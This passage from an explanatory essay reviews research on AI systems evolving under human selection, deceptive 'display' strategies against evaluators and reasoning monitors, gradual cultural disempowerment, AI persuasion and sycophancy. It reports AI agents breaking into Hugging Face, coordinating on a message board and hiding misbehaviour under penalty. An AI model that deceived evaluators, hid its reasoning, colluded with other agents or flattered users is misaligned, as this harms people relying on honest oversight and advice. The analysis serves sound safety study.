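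People can do much better by rewarding good behaviour all the time. Suppose that in normal cycles they also give the copies they judge to be aligned a bonus, worth a fraction B of a self-directed copy's usual number of successors. Selection then favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. If people are right 90 per cent of the time (s = 0.9) and the service costs 10 per cent (c = 0.1), a bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost. Accuracy takes the place of kinship because it determines how much of the reward reaches the copies that provide the service.

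### How the protection erodes

A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on people. If failures occur in 5 per cent of cycles, helping people takes 10 per cent of resources, and people are right 95 per cent of the time, each unit spent on helping secures nine units of restoration. As long as backups provide less than that per unit, selection favours a lineage in which about 45 per cent of copies help. Once backups provide more, the favoured share drops abruptly to zero. Similarly, a shop that gives generously to the volunteer fire brigade might stop once it can afford sprinklers. Years of good behaviour would give people little warning that a lineage was about to stop helping.

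Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people judge perfectly and q is 0.05, so that selection favours an aligned share of about 15 per cent. If the number of copies quadruples while people's total capacity to restore them stays the same, each copy gets a quarter as much help on average. That raises q to 0.20, and the favoured share falls below half a per cent. Lo and Zhao prove that alignment eventually disappears permanently if the AI population can keep growing without any human help. If it cannot, failures keep reducing the population, and alignment may return. Growth matters less if one repair, such as a software patch, can fix every copy.

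People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who leave it to others enjoy the same well-behaved machines. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of people, those who check and those who help machines indiscriminately. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and their share of the population shrinks towards zero. If checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it, because a few checkers barely affect which AI lineages succeed.

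Inheritance is an odd way to model this, since people can stop checking within a week, while a genetic change would take many generations. But the problem does not depend on inheritance. For example, each resident of a block of flats may hope that somebody else is reading the builder's invoices. The problem also has familiar solutions, such as using taxes to pay restaurant inspectors, so that diners benefit from clean kitchens without inspecting them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their result.

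### When some alignment is too little

The aligned share that is best for a lineage's growth need not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity adds to human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Human growth per generation is then

g + E[fb − (1 − f)d],

where g is growth without AI, E is people's exposure to AI activity, b is the benefit from aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share of more than d/(b + d). Where the harm is half as large as the benefit, that is a third. A lineage with perfect human judges and a q of 0.05 would provide only about 15 per cent. If it could also outgrow people without their help, the human population would eventually shrink towards zero, even though some of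 the machines would still be helping.

To see how demanding this is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for machines that cannot restore themselves. With no rewards in normal times, the favoured share was high enough for people in 2.4 per cent of the draws. High accuracy raised this figure to 10.4 per cent, and a normal-time reward of 20 per cent raised it to 36.4 per cent. When they made failures more frequent, judgement more accurate, the service cheaper and the required share lower all at once, the figure reached 99.7 per cent. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody has good measurements of the values.

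The result also depends heavily on d, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive. Self-directed machines might harm people by competing for land and electricity, for example. If the harm were small enough for ordinary human growth to outweigh it, people would need no alignment to survive.

Complete dependence gives people some protection, even when the machines provide too little help. If machines cannot restore themselves, fewer people means fewer repairs. Failures then reduce the AI population and weaken its harmful effect, so the human population cannot permanently fall to zero. In one simulation, people declined, AI collapsed, people recovered and AI grew again, much as the numbers of lynx and hares rise and fall together. Butler was right about this extreme case, although the protection does not prevent the declines.

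The outcome depends more on chance when machines can partly restore themselves. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population can restore more copies, raising the aligned share and helping people multiply further. At the start, the aligned share was below the 32 per cent that people needed. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the spread of AI, and human numbers grew enough to lift the share above 32 per cent. Another run with the same starting point had only one early failure, so AI spread too quickly and people began a self-reinforcing decline. People avoided such a decline in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

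### Penalties that favour a good appearance

For now, people decide which systems to deploy and fund, as well as what to repair. The debate about breeding AI is largely about whether that control leads to the traits people want. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes some of the successors of any copy people judge to be self-directed. They compare four inherited strategies. A self-directed copy carries on and risks the penalty. A compliant copy really does help. A "display" copy is self-directed but uses resources to look aligned, and an "escape" copy uses resources to spread through channels that people do not control.

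In their example, compliance costs 10 per cent of a copy's successors, display 15 per cent and escape 20 per cent. People misjudge self-directed and compliant copies 10 per cent of the time. Relative to a self-directed copy that faces no penalty, the strategies leave these numbers of successors:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
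| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance is the better strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh what copies give up by helping, while a stronger one hurts misjudged compliant copies so much that a reliable disguise works better. In this example, better checking does more good than harsher punishment, because halving the error rate to 5 per cent would remove the upper limit and make compliance the better strategy even with a penalty of 100 per cent.

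Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This happened during training rather than in competition between lineages, but it shows that present systems can find the "display" strategy.

Alignment that people establish by control can also fade once control ends. If people then restore copies at random, a service that puts a fully aligned lineage at a 5 per cent disadvantage shrinks it by 5 per cent relative to a self-directed lineage in every normal cycle. After 50 cycles, or about one human generation, its relative size has fallen to around 8 per cent of what it was. It falls to 28 per cent with 25 cycles per human generation, and to 0.2 per cent with 120. Faster adaptation by machines therefore does make displacement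 more likely in this case, because people have less time to notice and respond.

Alignment declines much more slowly if people still reward good behaviour, but too little to prevent the decline. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases with 50 cycles per human generation. The average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more throughout the first human generation, although selection was pushing it towards 48, 38 and 20 per cent. The population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels, so anyone who assessed the machines soon after control ended would have greatly overestimated how many would stay aligned.

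Control also requires people who can manage without machines. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao find that selection among people favours a share of independence equal to the chance of a major AI failure divided by the proportion of offspring lost by staying independent. If such failures strike one human generation in ten and independence reduces a person's offspring by 30 per cent, the share is a third. The machines' insurance follows the same formula, p/c. When failures are rare, machines therefore have less reason to help people, and people have less reason to keep the skills that would let them refuse that help. In Alfvén's tale, people had lost those skills by the time the power failed.

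### Machines that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's lineages inherit a fixed tendency, but an advanced AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a tree of programs that keeps branching. People can't control how likely a program is to design each possible successor, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive. This amount is the program's fitness, so the machines depend completely on people.

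Fitness need not rise in such a world, because a program that does well may design poor successors. Suppose design A scores 10 but all its descendants score 6, while design B and all its descendants score 8. After one generation, A leads by 10 to 8. After two, B leads by 64 to 60, and after ten, B's line is about eleven times as large as A's. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(t) is the size of the line after t generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows. It is 6 for A and 8 for B. A branch whose exponent is lower than that of the whole population eventually becomes a negligible share of the population.

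Harris then adds a locking condition, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself, so a good design survives even if all its other successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable design can attain, because locked copies of a design close to that level multiply faster than less fit programs and take over.

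Machines' dependence on people is good for people only if people reward what they want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two traits evolve independently, and the locking condition and the upper limit both hold, selection drives both to their maximum, so people get machines that are very capable but also as deceptive as they can usefully be.

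Deception can even displace capability when a design must trade one for the other. Suppose an honest design scores 10, all of it for useful work, while a less capable one scores 12, with 8 for useful work and 4 for misleading the evaluators. If both start out equally common and are copied unchanged in proportion to their scores, the ratio of deceptive to honest designs grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations the deceptive design is about six times as common as the honest one and makes up 86 per cent of the population. The people who allocate the computing power would see steady progress, because the average score would have risen from 11 to about 11.7, even though the average amount of useful work would have fallen from 9 to about 8.3.

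This is a serious problem for Butler's conjecture. Harris's machines cannot run without people's approval, and that dependence gives them a reason to deceive people. Lo and Zhao's accuracy threshold reflects the same problem, since machines gain from treating people well only to the extent that people can tell how they are being treated.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, because programs would then have no human judge to deceive. He recognises that programs could still exploit flaws in the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Many services that people want have no such test. Harris also notes that even if nearly all programs end up with high scores, people are not safe if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe.

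### What survives more realistic assumptions

Lo and Zhao's strongest numerical results depend on copies choosing independently whether to help people, but copies with identical weights may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If all copies in a lineage act together in each cycle, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With failures in 2 per cent of cycles, a 10 per cent penalty and perfect judges, full alignment then requires q to be below about 0.006. When copies act independently, the limit for any alignment is 0.20. Alignment can still be favoured as insurance when copies act together, but a very small capacity for self-restoration is enough to remove that advantage.

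Real systems also have more than two ways to behave. Customers pay for many services, and in those cases a system spreads by helping people. The models cover only behavior that is good for people but slows a system's spread. For such behavior, the argument about shared benefits holds however many options there are, because a lineage gains no advantage over its competitors from a benefit that they all receive.

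Both models also simplify how people respond. Harris gives each program a permanent score, whereas people can change a test after discovering that a program cheated on it. Lo and Zhao mostly hold people's accuracy fixed or let it change through inheritance, but people can also learn, and may become much better judges within a few years. Machines could also influence their judges, for instance by helping to write the rules for evaluating machines. More flexible responses could move people to either side of the thresholds, and the models don't show which.

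Harris's programs don't communicate or respond to what others do. Real AI systems might expose one another's deception, which could make deceiving people a disadvantage, or cover for one another, which would make it more advantageous. His conclusion that selection favours deception therefore holds only as long as deception adds to fitness, which depends on how well people, and any machines that help them, can catch it.

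Another limit is that people and AI coexist in Lo and Zhao's model when both populations keep growing, regardless of who makes the decisions. By that standard, cattle coexist with people. If people kept rewarding helpful machines accurately and the machines kept needing people, the human population could grow larger than ever while people had no say in what the machines did with the rest of the world.

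## How machines could displace people from cultural life without conflict

Culture depends on people even more than machines do. A lullaby disappears if nobody sings it, records it or writes it down, and a custom ends when the last people who practice it stop. This dependence has given people influence over their culture without their having to fight for it. They could lose that influence without conflict if machines began to compose lullabies, choose which ones children hear and sing them.

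In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this displacement as part of a wider danger. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a seizure of power. They expect this to happen in the economy and government as well as in culture, which they take to include beliefs, practices and values along with art and media.

### Why culture has had to suit people

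Some ideas and customs spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe or a fair way of settling quarrels does. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, like a chain letter that threatens bad luck. Both kinds need human hosts, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits the harm they can do. The Shakers, for example, an American religious community that forbade sex and marriage, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century. They could replace themselves only by recruiting outsiders and adopting children, and today only a handful remain.

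Cultures have needed people to survive, which gives people some protection from harmful customs. This protection is weak, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries without destroying the society that practised it. People also shape their culture deliberately, by teaching, criticising and banning things. But the unplanned protection is easy to overlook because every known culture has needed people.

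Earlier technologies changed how culture spread but still depended on people. A printing press could produce a thousand copies of a pamphlet, but people had to write it and think it worth passing on. An AI system can write the pamphlet, decide who sees it and argue for it with a doubtful reader. If such systems did enough of this work, a pamphlet could spread because it was easy for them to process and reproduce, regardless of how it affected people.

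Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) claims that the AI training loop, rather than people, spread this character. That overstates the machines' part, since Sydney reached the training data only because people found it fascinating enough to share.

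Sahoo more usefully separates three ways in which AI could displace people from culture. Machines can take over making cultural works, choosing what spreads, and taking part in the conversations where people form and test their beliefs and values. Someone who plays in a band, lends a friend a record and later argues with him about it has done all three.

### Making things

AI displaces artists mainly by being cheap. A hotel that wants quiet guitar music in its lobby can now have hours of it for almost nothing, so the guitarist who used to record such music loses the fee. She may also lose the paid practice that would have made her good enough to record something of her own.

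The supply of machine-made music has grown very quickly. Deezer, a French streaming service, checks new tracks with its own detector. Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* reports that Deezer found about 18,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 (18 per cent of uploads) and 75,000 a day by April 2026 (44 per cent). Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) puts Deezer's October figure at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

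People listen to AI music far less than the number of uploads suggests. AI tracks account for between 1 and 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In a typical fraud, somebody uploads tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) puts the fraudulent share across the whole catalogue at 8 per cent. If 3 per cent of streams are of AI tracks and 85 per cent of these are fraudulent, about one stream in 220 is a person listening to AI music.

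These figures come from a company that sells its detector, and they don't measure taste alone, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Listening may be higher elsewhere. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, but one track among hundreds reveals little about what they play. Similarly, a song made with the AI music generator Suno reached number one on the US iTunes chart in April, but Simpson notes that so few people now buy music there that nobody knows how many copies this took.

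In writing too, AI has spread less on the most central websites than across the web as a whole. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages captured between 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the text and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using older pages and labelled examples. By the end of the period, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, and 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

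The number of links to a site is only a rough guide to how many people read it. The figures also overstate the loss of human makers, because a hairdresser who asks a chatbot to tidy her price list still takes part in cultural life. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for July 2026. The Pew Research Center counted only strong signs of AI authorship and did not correct for its detector's errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

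Growth in AI-generated writing may also have slowed where writers compete hardest for readers. According to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the AI-generated share of new articles stayed near 50 per cent for five quarters up to early 2026. The suggested reason, which is a guess, is that publishers found such articles did badly in search results.

Even people who keep writing may produce more similar work. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, but the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

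AI wording has spread too. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* reports Pew's finding that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", appear more than twice as often on the web as in 2023. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in recorded academic talks and podcasts also began to use some of ChatGPT's favourite words more often after its release. Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI's help. But people can pick up "delve" from a chatbot and still use it to express their own opinions, so borrowed vocabulary is weak evidence that people have lost influence.

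### Whether audiences care who made it

Human makers could keep their role if audiences want human work for its own sake. In 2026, the market research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. Eighty per cent wanted labels on AI music, and 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement. Among streaming users, 60 per cent wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts.

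Listeners cannot easily act on these preferences. In the 2025 survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97 per cent failed to tell them apart. Someone guessing at random about each song would get all three right one time in eight, so either the songs misled people or the scoring required more than three correct guesses. A year later, 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Many were probably wrong, given that 57 per cent did have such tracks, although that figure comes from a different group of people.

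A difference can matter to people even when they can't detect it. A woman might be unable to tell her grandmother's ring from a good copy and still be very upset to learn that a jeweller had swapped them. In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures and randomly labelled some of them as human work. People liked those pictures more and found them more profound.

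Ratings in an experiment are easier to give than money or attention. But audiences have sometimes paid for human performance when a machine could do better. Far more people watch chess grandmasters than watch the programs that can beat them.

A preference for human authorship protects some makers much better than others. Fans care who their favourite singer is and whether she really went through the divorce she sings about, but few callers care who composed a bank's hold music. Human makers could therefore remain at the centre of culture while many of them lost the routine work that used to pay their rent. The preference also protects makers only if their work is reliably labelled as human, which depends on whoever controls distribution.

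### Choosing what spreads

People used to discover most books and songs through other people, such as a librarian or an older cousin. Recommendation systems now do much of this work by predicting what each user will click, watch or play to the end. People still influence the results, because the systems learn from their behaviour, but a click is a poor way to express a judgement. A teacher, by contrast, can correctly judge that a bored pupil would enjoy a novel he would never have chosen himself.

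Generative AI takes this further because the same system can filter culture and add to it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leaves open how this will affect cultural variety. Language models learn from present culture and reproduce it around the world, which could preserve today's norms and biases, and later models will then learn from text that earlier ones shaped. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about speed, because they expect machines to test new variants of a conspiracy theory or an addictive game faster than people can learn to resist them. Both could happen at once, since a system might keep inventing new slogans for the same few prejudices.

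Selection by machines also changes what people make. Video makers already choose titles to suit a ranking algorithm. If most people got the news from an AI assistant's summary, reporters would have to write for the assistant first, and they would have little reason to spend an afternoon on a detail that summaries usually dropped. Kulveit and colleagues expect human creators to cater increasingly to AI audiences.

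Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and it plans to let users exclude such tracks from searches too. An AI system detects the tracks, but people decided what it should look for and why. However, those people were a few managers deciding for millions of listeners.

The evidence on how strongly ranking systems shape beliefs is also mixed, although Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users the latest posts first, instead of those an algorithm had picked. After three months, these users had seen quite different posts, but their political attitudes had barely changed. The experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because these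 users' friends, and the politicians they followed, were still writing posts to suit the algorithm.

### Being the people with whom others form their beliefs

People work out much of what they believe by talking. A student tries out a political opinion on her flatmate, sees him wince, and drops it or finds a better argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people can't easily get unlimited patience and understanding from others, and that AI can supply something like both at any hour. Sahoo considers this the deepest form of displacement, because a value that people work out only with machines no longer has to make sense to another person.

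The best measurements concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Others chatted about a neutral topic instead. The researchers recruited semi-finalists and champions from major debating competitions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later experiments added coaching for the debaters and included professional canvassers.

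| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion also correlated more strongly with the number of checkable claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

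The effect extended to charitable donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised them by about 21 pence.

Most of this influence wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's politics. Talking to the same assistant every day might have a much stronger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

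The AI in these experiments also argued for whatever position the researchers gave it. If a charity replaces its canvassers with such a system, the canvassers lose a cultural role while the charity keeps its purpose and gains influence. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could give power to organisations that can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could equally help a small campaign against a rich one. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may listen much less to an unfamiliar chatbot than to a friend.

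AI companions come closer to replacing human friends. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of US teenagers had tried one, and about half used one regularly. In a four-week study of nearly a thousand adults that year by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who spent more time using ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and to see less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more, rather than the reverse.

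AI can also help people talk to each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research in which AI suggestions made people better at offering support to others with mental health problems. The person in distress still communicates with a human.

Moral advice is a more worrying case. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, 11 AI models approved of the behaviour users described about 50 per cent more often than people did. In the study's experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received flattering answers about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also preferred the flattering model and trusted it more. A sister who tells someone to apologise is less pleasant to consult, so she can lose her role as an adviser without anyone deciding to stop listening to her.

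### Whether people would notice

Sahoo argues that cultural displacement is hard to notice because culture shapes what people want. People who cannot find work know that something is wrong, but if culture drifted away from their interests, they might experience it as a change of taste. He defines memetic capture as a process in which machines displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture until it no longer mainly serves them and they can no longer recognise what has happened.

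The danger is plausible, but the argument can become circular. Complaints about AI show that people have noticed the change, but if people are content, Sahoo can say that the capture is complete. Some people clearly are noticing, since the share of Americans in the Deezer survey who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 per cent. Sahoo could reasonably answer that these people grew up with human music and can compare AI music with it. Their grandchildren will be a harder test because they may not be able to make that comparison.

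To avoid relying on how people feel, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence. It is a weighted average of four measures: the human-made share of what people watch, hear and read, the share of selection decisions that people make, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is compared with human work. If a country scored 98, 30, 90 and 80 per cent on these, with equal weights, its index would be 74.5. If the human share of selection then fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the index would still be 69.5, although people would have lost most of their remaining say over what spreads.

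Sahoo tries to prevent this by requiring a review whenever any measure falls by more than a set amount within twelve months. However, a measure that fell two points a year would never trigger a five-point threshold, even though it would drop from 30 to 10 in ten years. To catch gradual disempowerment, a rule would need to compare the present with a much earlier date as well as with last year.

### The case that AI is a cultural technology

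Some researchers think it is a mistake to divide people from machines in this way. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and argue that people should not regard the models as intelligent agents. A language model compresses an enormous amount of human writing into a form that people can query and rearrange, much as a market price compresses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

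On this view, models depend on people at every stage. People wrote the texts and rated the answers, and users supply the questions and knowledge that produce useful results. Farrell and colleagues argue that only people and other animals that can test their ideas against a changing world form new beliefs, goals and theories. If nobody innovated, they argue, there would be no point in imitating anyone. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* adds that one could in principle trace a model's output back to particular texts and their authors, so a user who seems to be alone with a machine is in a relationship with many people.

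Farrell and colleagues accept that AI could do harm. A technology for spreading culture can disrupt a society, as print did when it helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They expect models to work best on what was common in their training data and worst on what was rare or new, which could make culture more uniform. They also hope that models with different perspectives could debate each other and find connections that people have missed. But they see the main conflict as one between people. If a company sells songs in the style of a living songwriter and pays her nothing, she loses income to the company's owners. Societies have dealt with such conflicts before through institutions that people had to fight for, such as libel law, peer review and financial regulation.

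This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to want power over culture, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require machines to want anything. Market pressures can close a town's last bookshop without any intention to do so, even if everyone there says they love bookshops. The two sides disagree mainly about whether human contributions will remain necessary.

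### Move 37 and the naming game

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game. It had trained first on human games and then by playing against itself, and Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the move to the self-play rather than to imitation. The next year, a version called AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

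AlphaGo's Move 37 is hard to describe as a summary of what people already knew. Farrell and colleagues can reply that they were writing about large models trained on human culture, and that AlphaGo was a different kind of system. People had also invented Go and defined winning, and they then studied the move and changed their own play. But the reply has become less convincing since 2025, because companies increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo learned from wins and losses. This can take a machine beyond human examples in fields with a reliable test, such as mathematics, but there is no such test for whether a poem is moving.

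Language models can also produce conventions that no person chose. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list without seeing each other's choice, and they scored if the names matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Some names won unusually often even when individual agents showed no preference for them, and a small minority that kept choosing a different name could make a group switch.

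People supplied the names, rules and rewards, so the experiment fits the view of AI as a technology fairly well. However, the selection took place entirely among machines, and tests of a single agent would not have predicted the result. In other experiments that Guilbeault and colleagues describe, AI agents that set prices for competing sellers drifted towards high prices without any explicit agreement. Shoppers would pay more because of such a convention, even though they had no part in making it.

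James Evans, a member of the cultural technology group, also wrote the 2026 paper with Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan. The paper keeps the comparison with markets and print but also describes AI as a "new actor" that changes the culture it measures. This seems right, because a technology made from human material can still have its own influence on what people do.

### Whether models still need human material

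If models keep needing new human work, somebody has a reason to keep people making it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can degrade without it. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models lost rare patterns first and eventually produced nonsense. This happens partly because random samples can miss rare patterns. If a dialect word appears in one sentence in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand sentences has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

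This collapse could affect real models. Visokay and colleagues note that the public web is models' largest source of training text and that a quarter of its pages now contain AI writing. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human text and add machine-made text to it. Models may therefore need an archive of human work more than a constant supply of new work. They can also get new training data from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

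The archive of past human work goes out of date, however. It can't show which jokes will seem funny next year, and the only test of a joke is whether people laugh. In areas like this, models will still need human reactions even if they no longer need human jokes. People would then have real influence over what gets made, but only by choosing among the works offered to them.

AI companies' need for human-made material also doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain the supply. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in countries with limited access to the chatbot. The site's answers had helped train the models that drew its users away. Because competitors can use public answers too, no company has much reason to pay for their upkeep by itself.

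### Culture made by and for machines

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. People might enjoy more and better music than ever, most of it made by machines, but have little influence over how the culture as a whole develops.

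In the extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mainly for one another. People might not understand it, or might become a resource in conflicts they could not follow between AI systems. Ideologies that ruin their human followers have tended to limit their own spread, but in this outcome they could survive in machines. The Shakers' rule against having children, for example, limited the spread of their faith, but it would not stop a belief from spreading among computers.

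Some parts of this process already exist. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which one model passed a preference to another through training data made up only of number sequences, even after researchers had filtered out every visible trace of the preference. People could not have recognised it by reading the numbers. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which had found one another, set up a message board and communicated in abbreviations. Investigators could read the board, but only after the damage had begun.

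A culture among machines would displace people only if it controlled something they need or consumed resources they would otherwise have used, and if it continued when they no longer wanted to pay for it. Its existence alone would not be enough, just as whale song does not displace human song. The fraudulent streams on Deezer are the nearest thing so far to songs by machines for machines, since software composes the tracks and bots play them. But people run these schemes to collect royalties, which Deezer withholds whenever it detects the fraud.

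## Whether human culture can adapt in time

People have had only a few years to get used to machines that compose, write and argue. Premise 5 of Burhoe's argument is that human culture cannot change fast enough to keep a role for people in such conditions. But a culture can change slowly for several reasons, and some have little to do with how fast people learn.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a technical change and the adjustment of customs, laws and beliefs to it. He thought that in modern times machines usually change first, and old customs then do harm until people replace them.

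Ogburn's most detailed example is industrial accidents in the United States. While most people farmed or worked with hand tools, serious accidents at work were rare, and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Railways and factories made accidents common, but an employer could avoid paying if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the injured worker had been careless, or if the danger was an ordinary part of the job. In one study of 902 accidents in New York, 44 per cent of the victims received nothing. The eventual solution was workmen's compensation, under which employers pay a set amount for each kind of injury, whoever was at fault. Ogburn estimated that the country needed such laws by some time between 1850 and 1870 and got them around 1915, a lag of about half a century.

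Very little of this delay came from slow learning. Germany had adopted a compensation scheme in 1884, and American legislators could have copied it. Once they began to act, the number of states with such laws rose quickly, from five at the start of 1912 to 40 by 1920. Ogburn blamed the earlier delay partly on legislatures that met only every two years, and partly on divided interests, since the workers who got hurt were not the people who would have to pay for the reform. A society can therefore take decades to adapt even when it knows what it should do.

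*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the idea of cultural lag as subjective. Anyone who measures a lag has to decide when the new arrangement became necessary, and a factory owner in 1870 might have denied that it ever was. The idea also seems to imply that custom must always adjust to technology, though a town with too many cars can close streets to them instead of widening the streets.

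### A small model of the lag

Ogburn expected lags to pile up. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, because each new one can combine with a larger stock of old ones.

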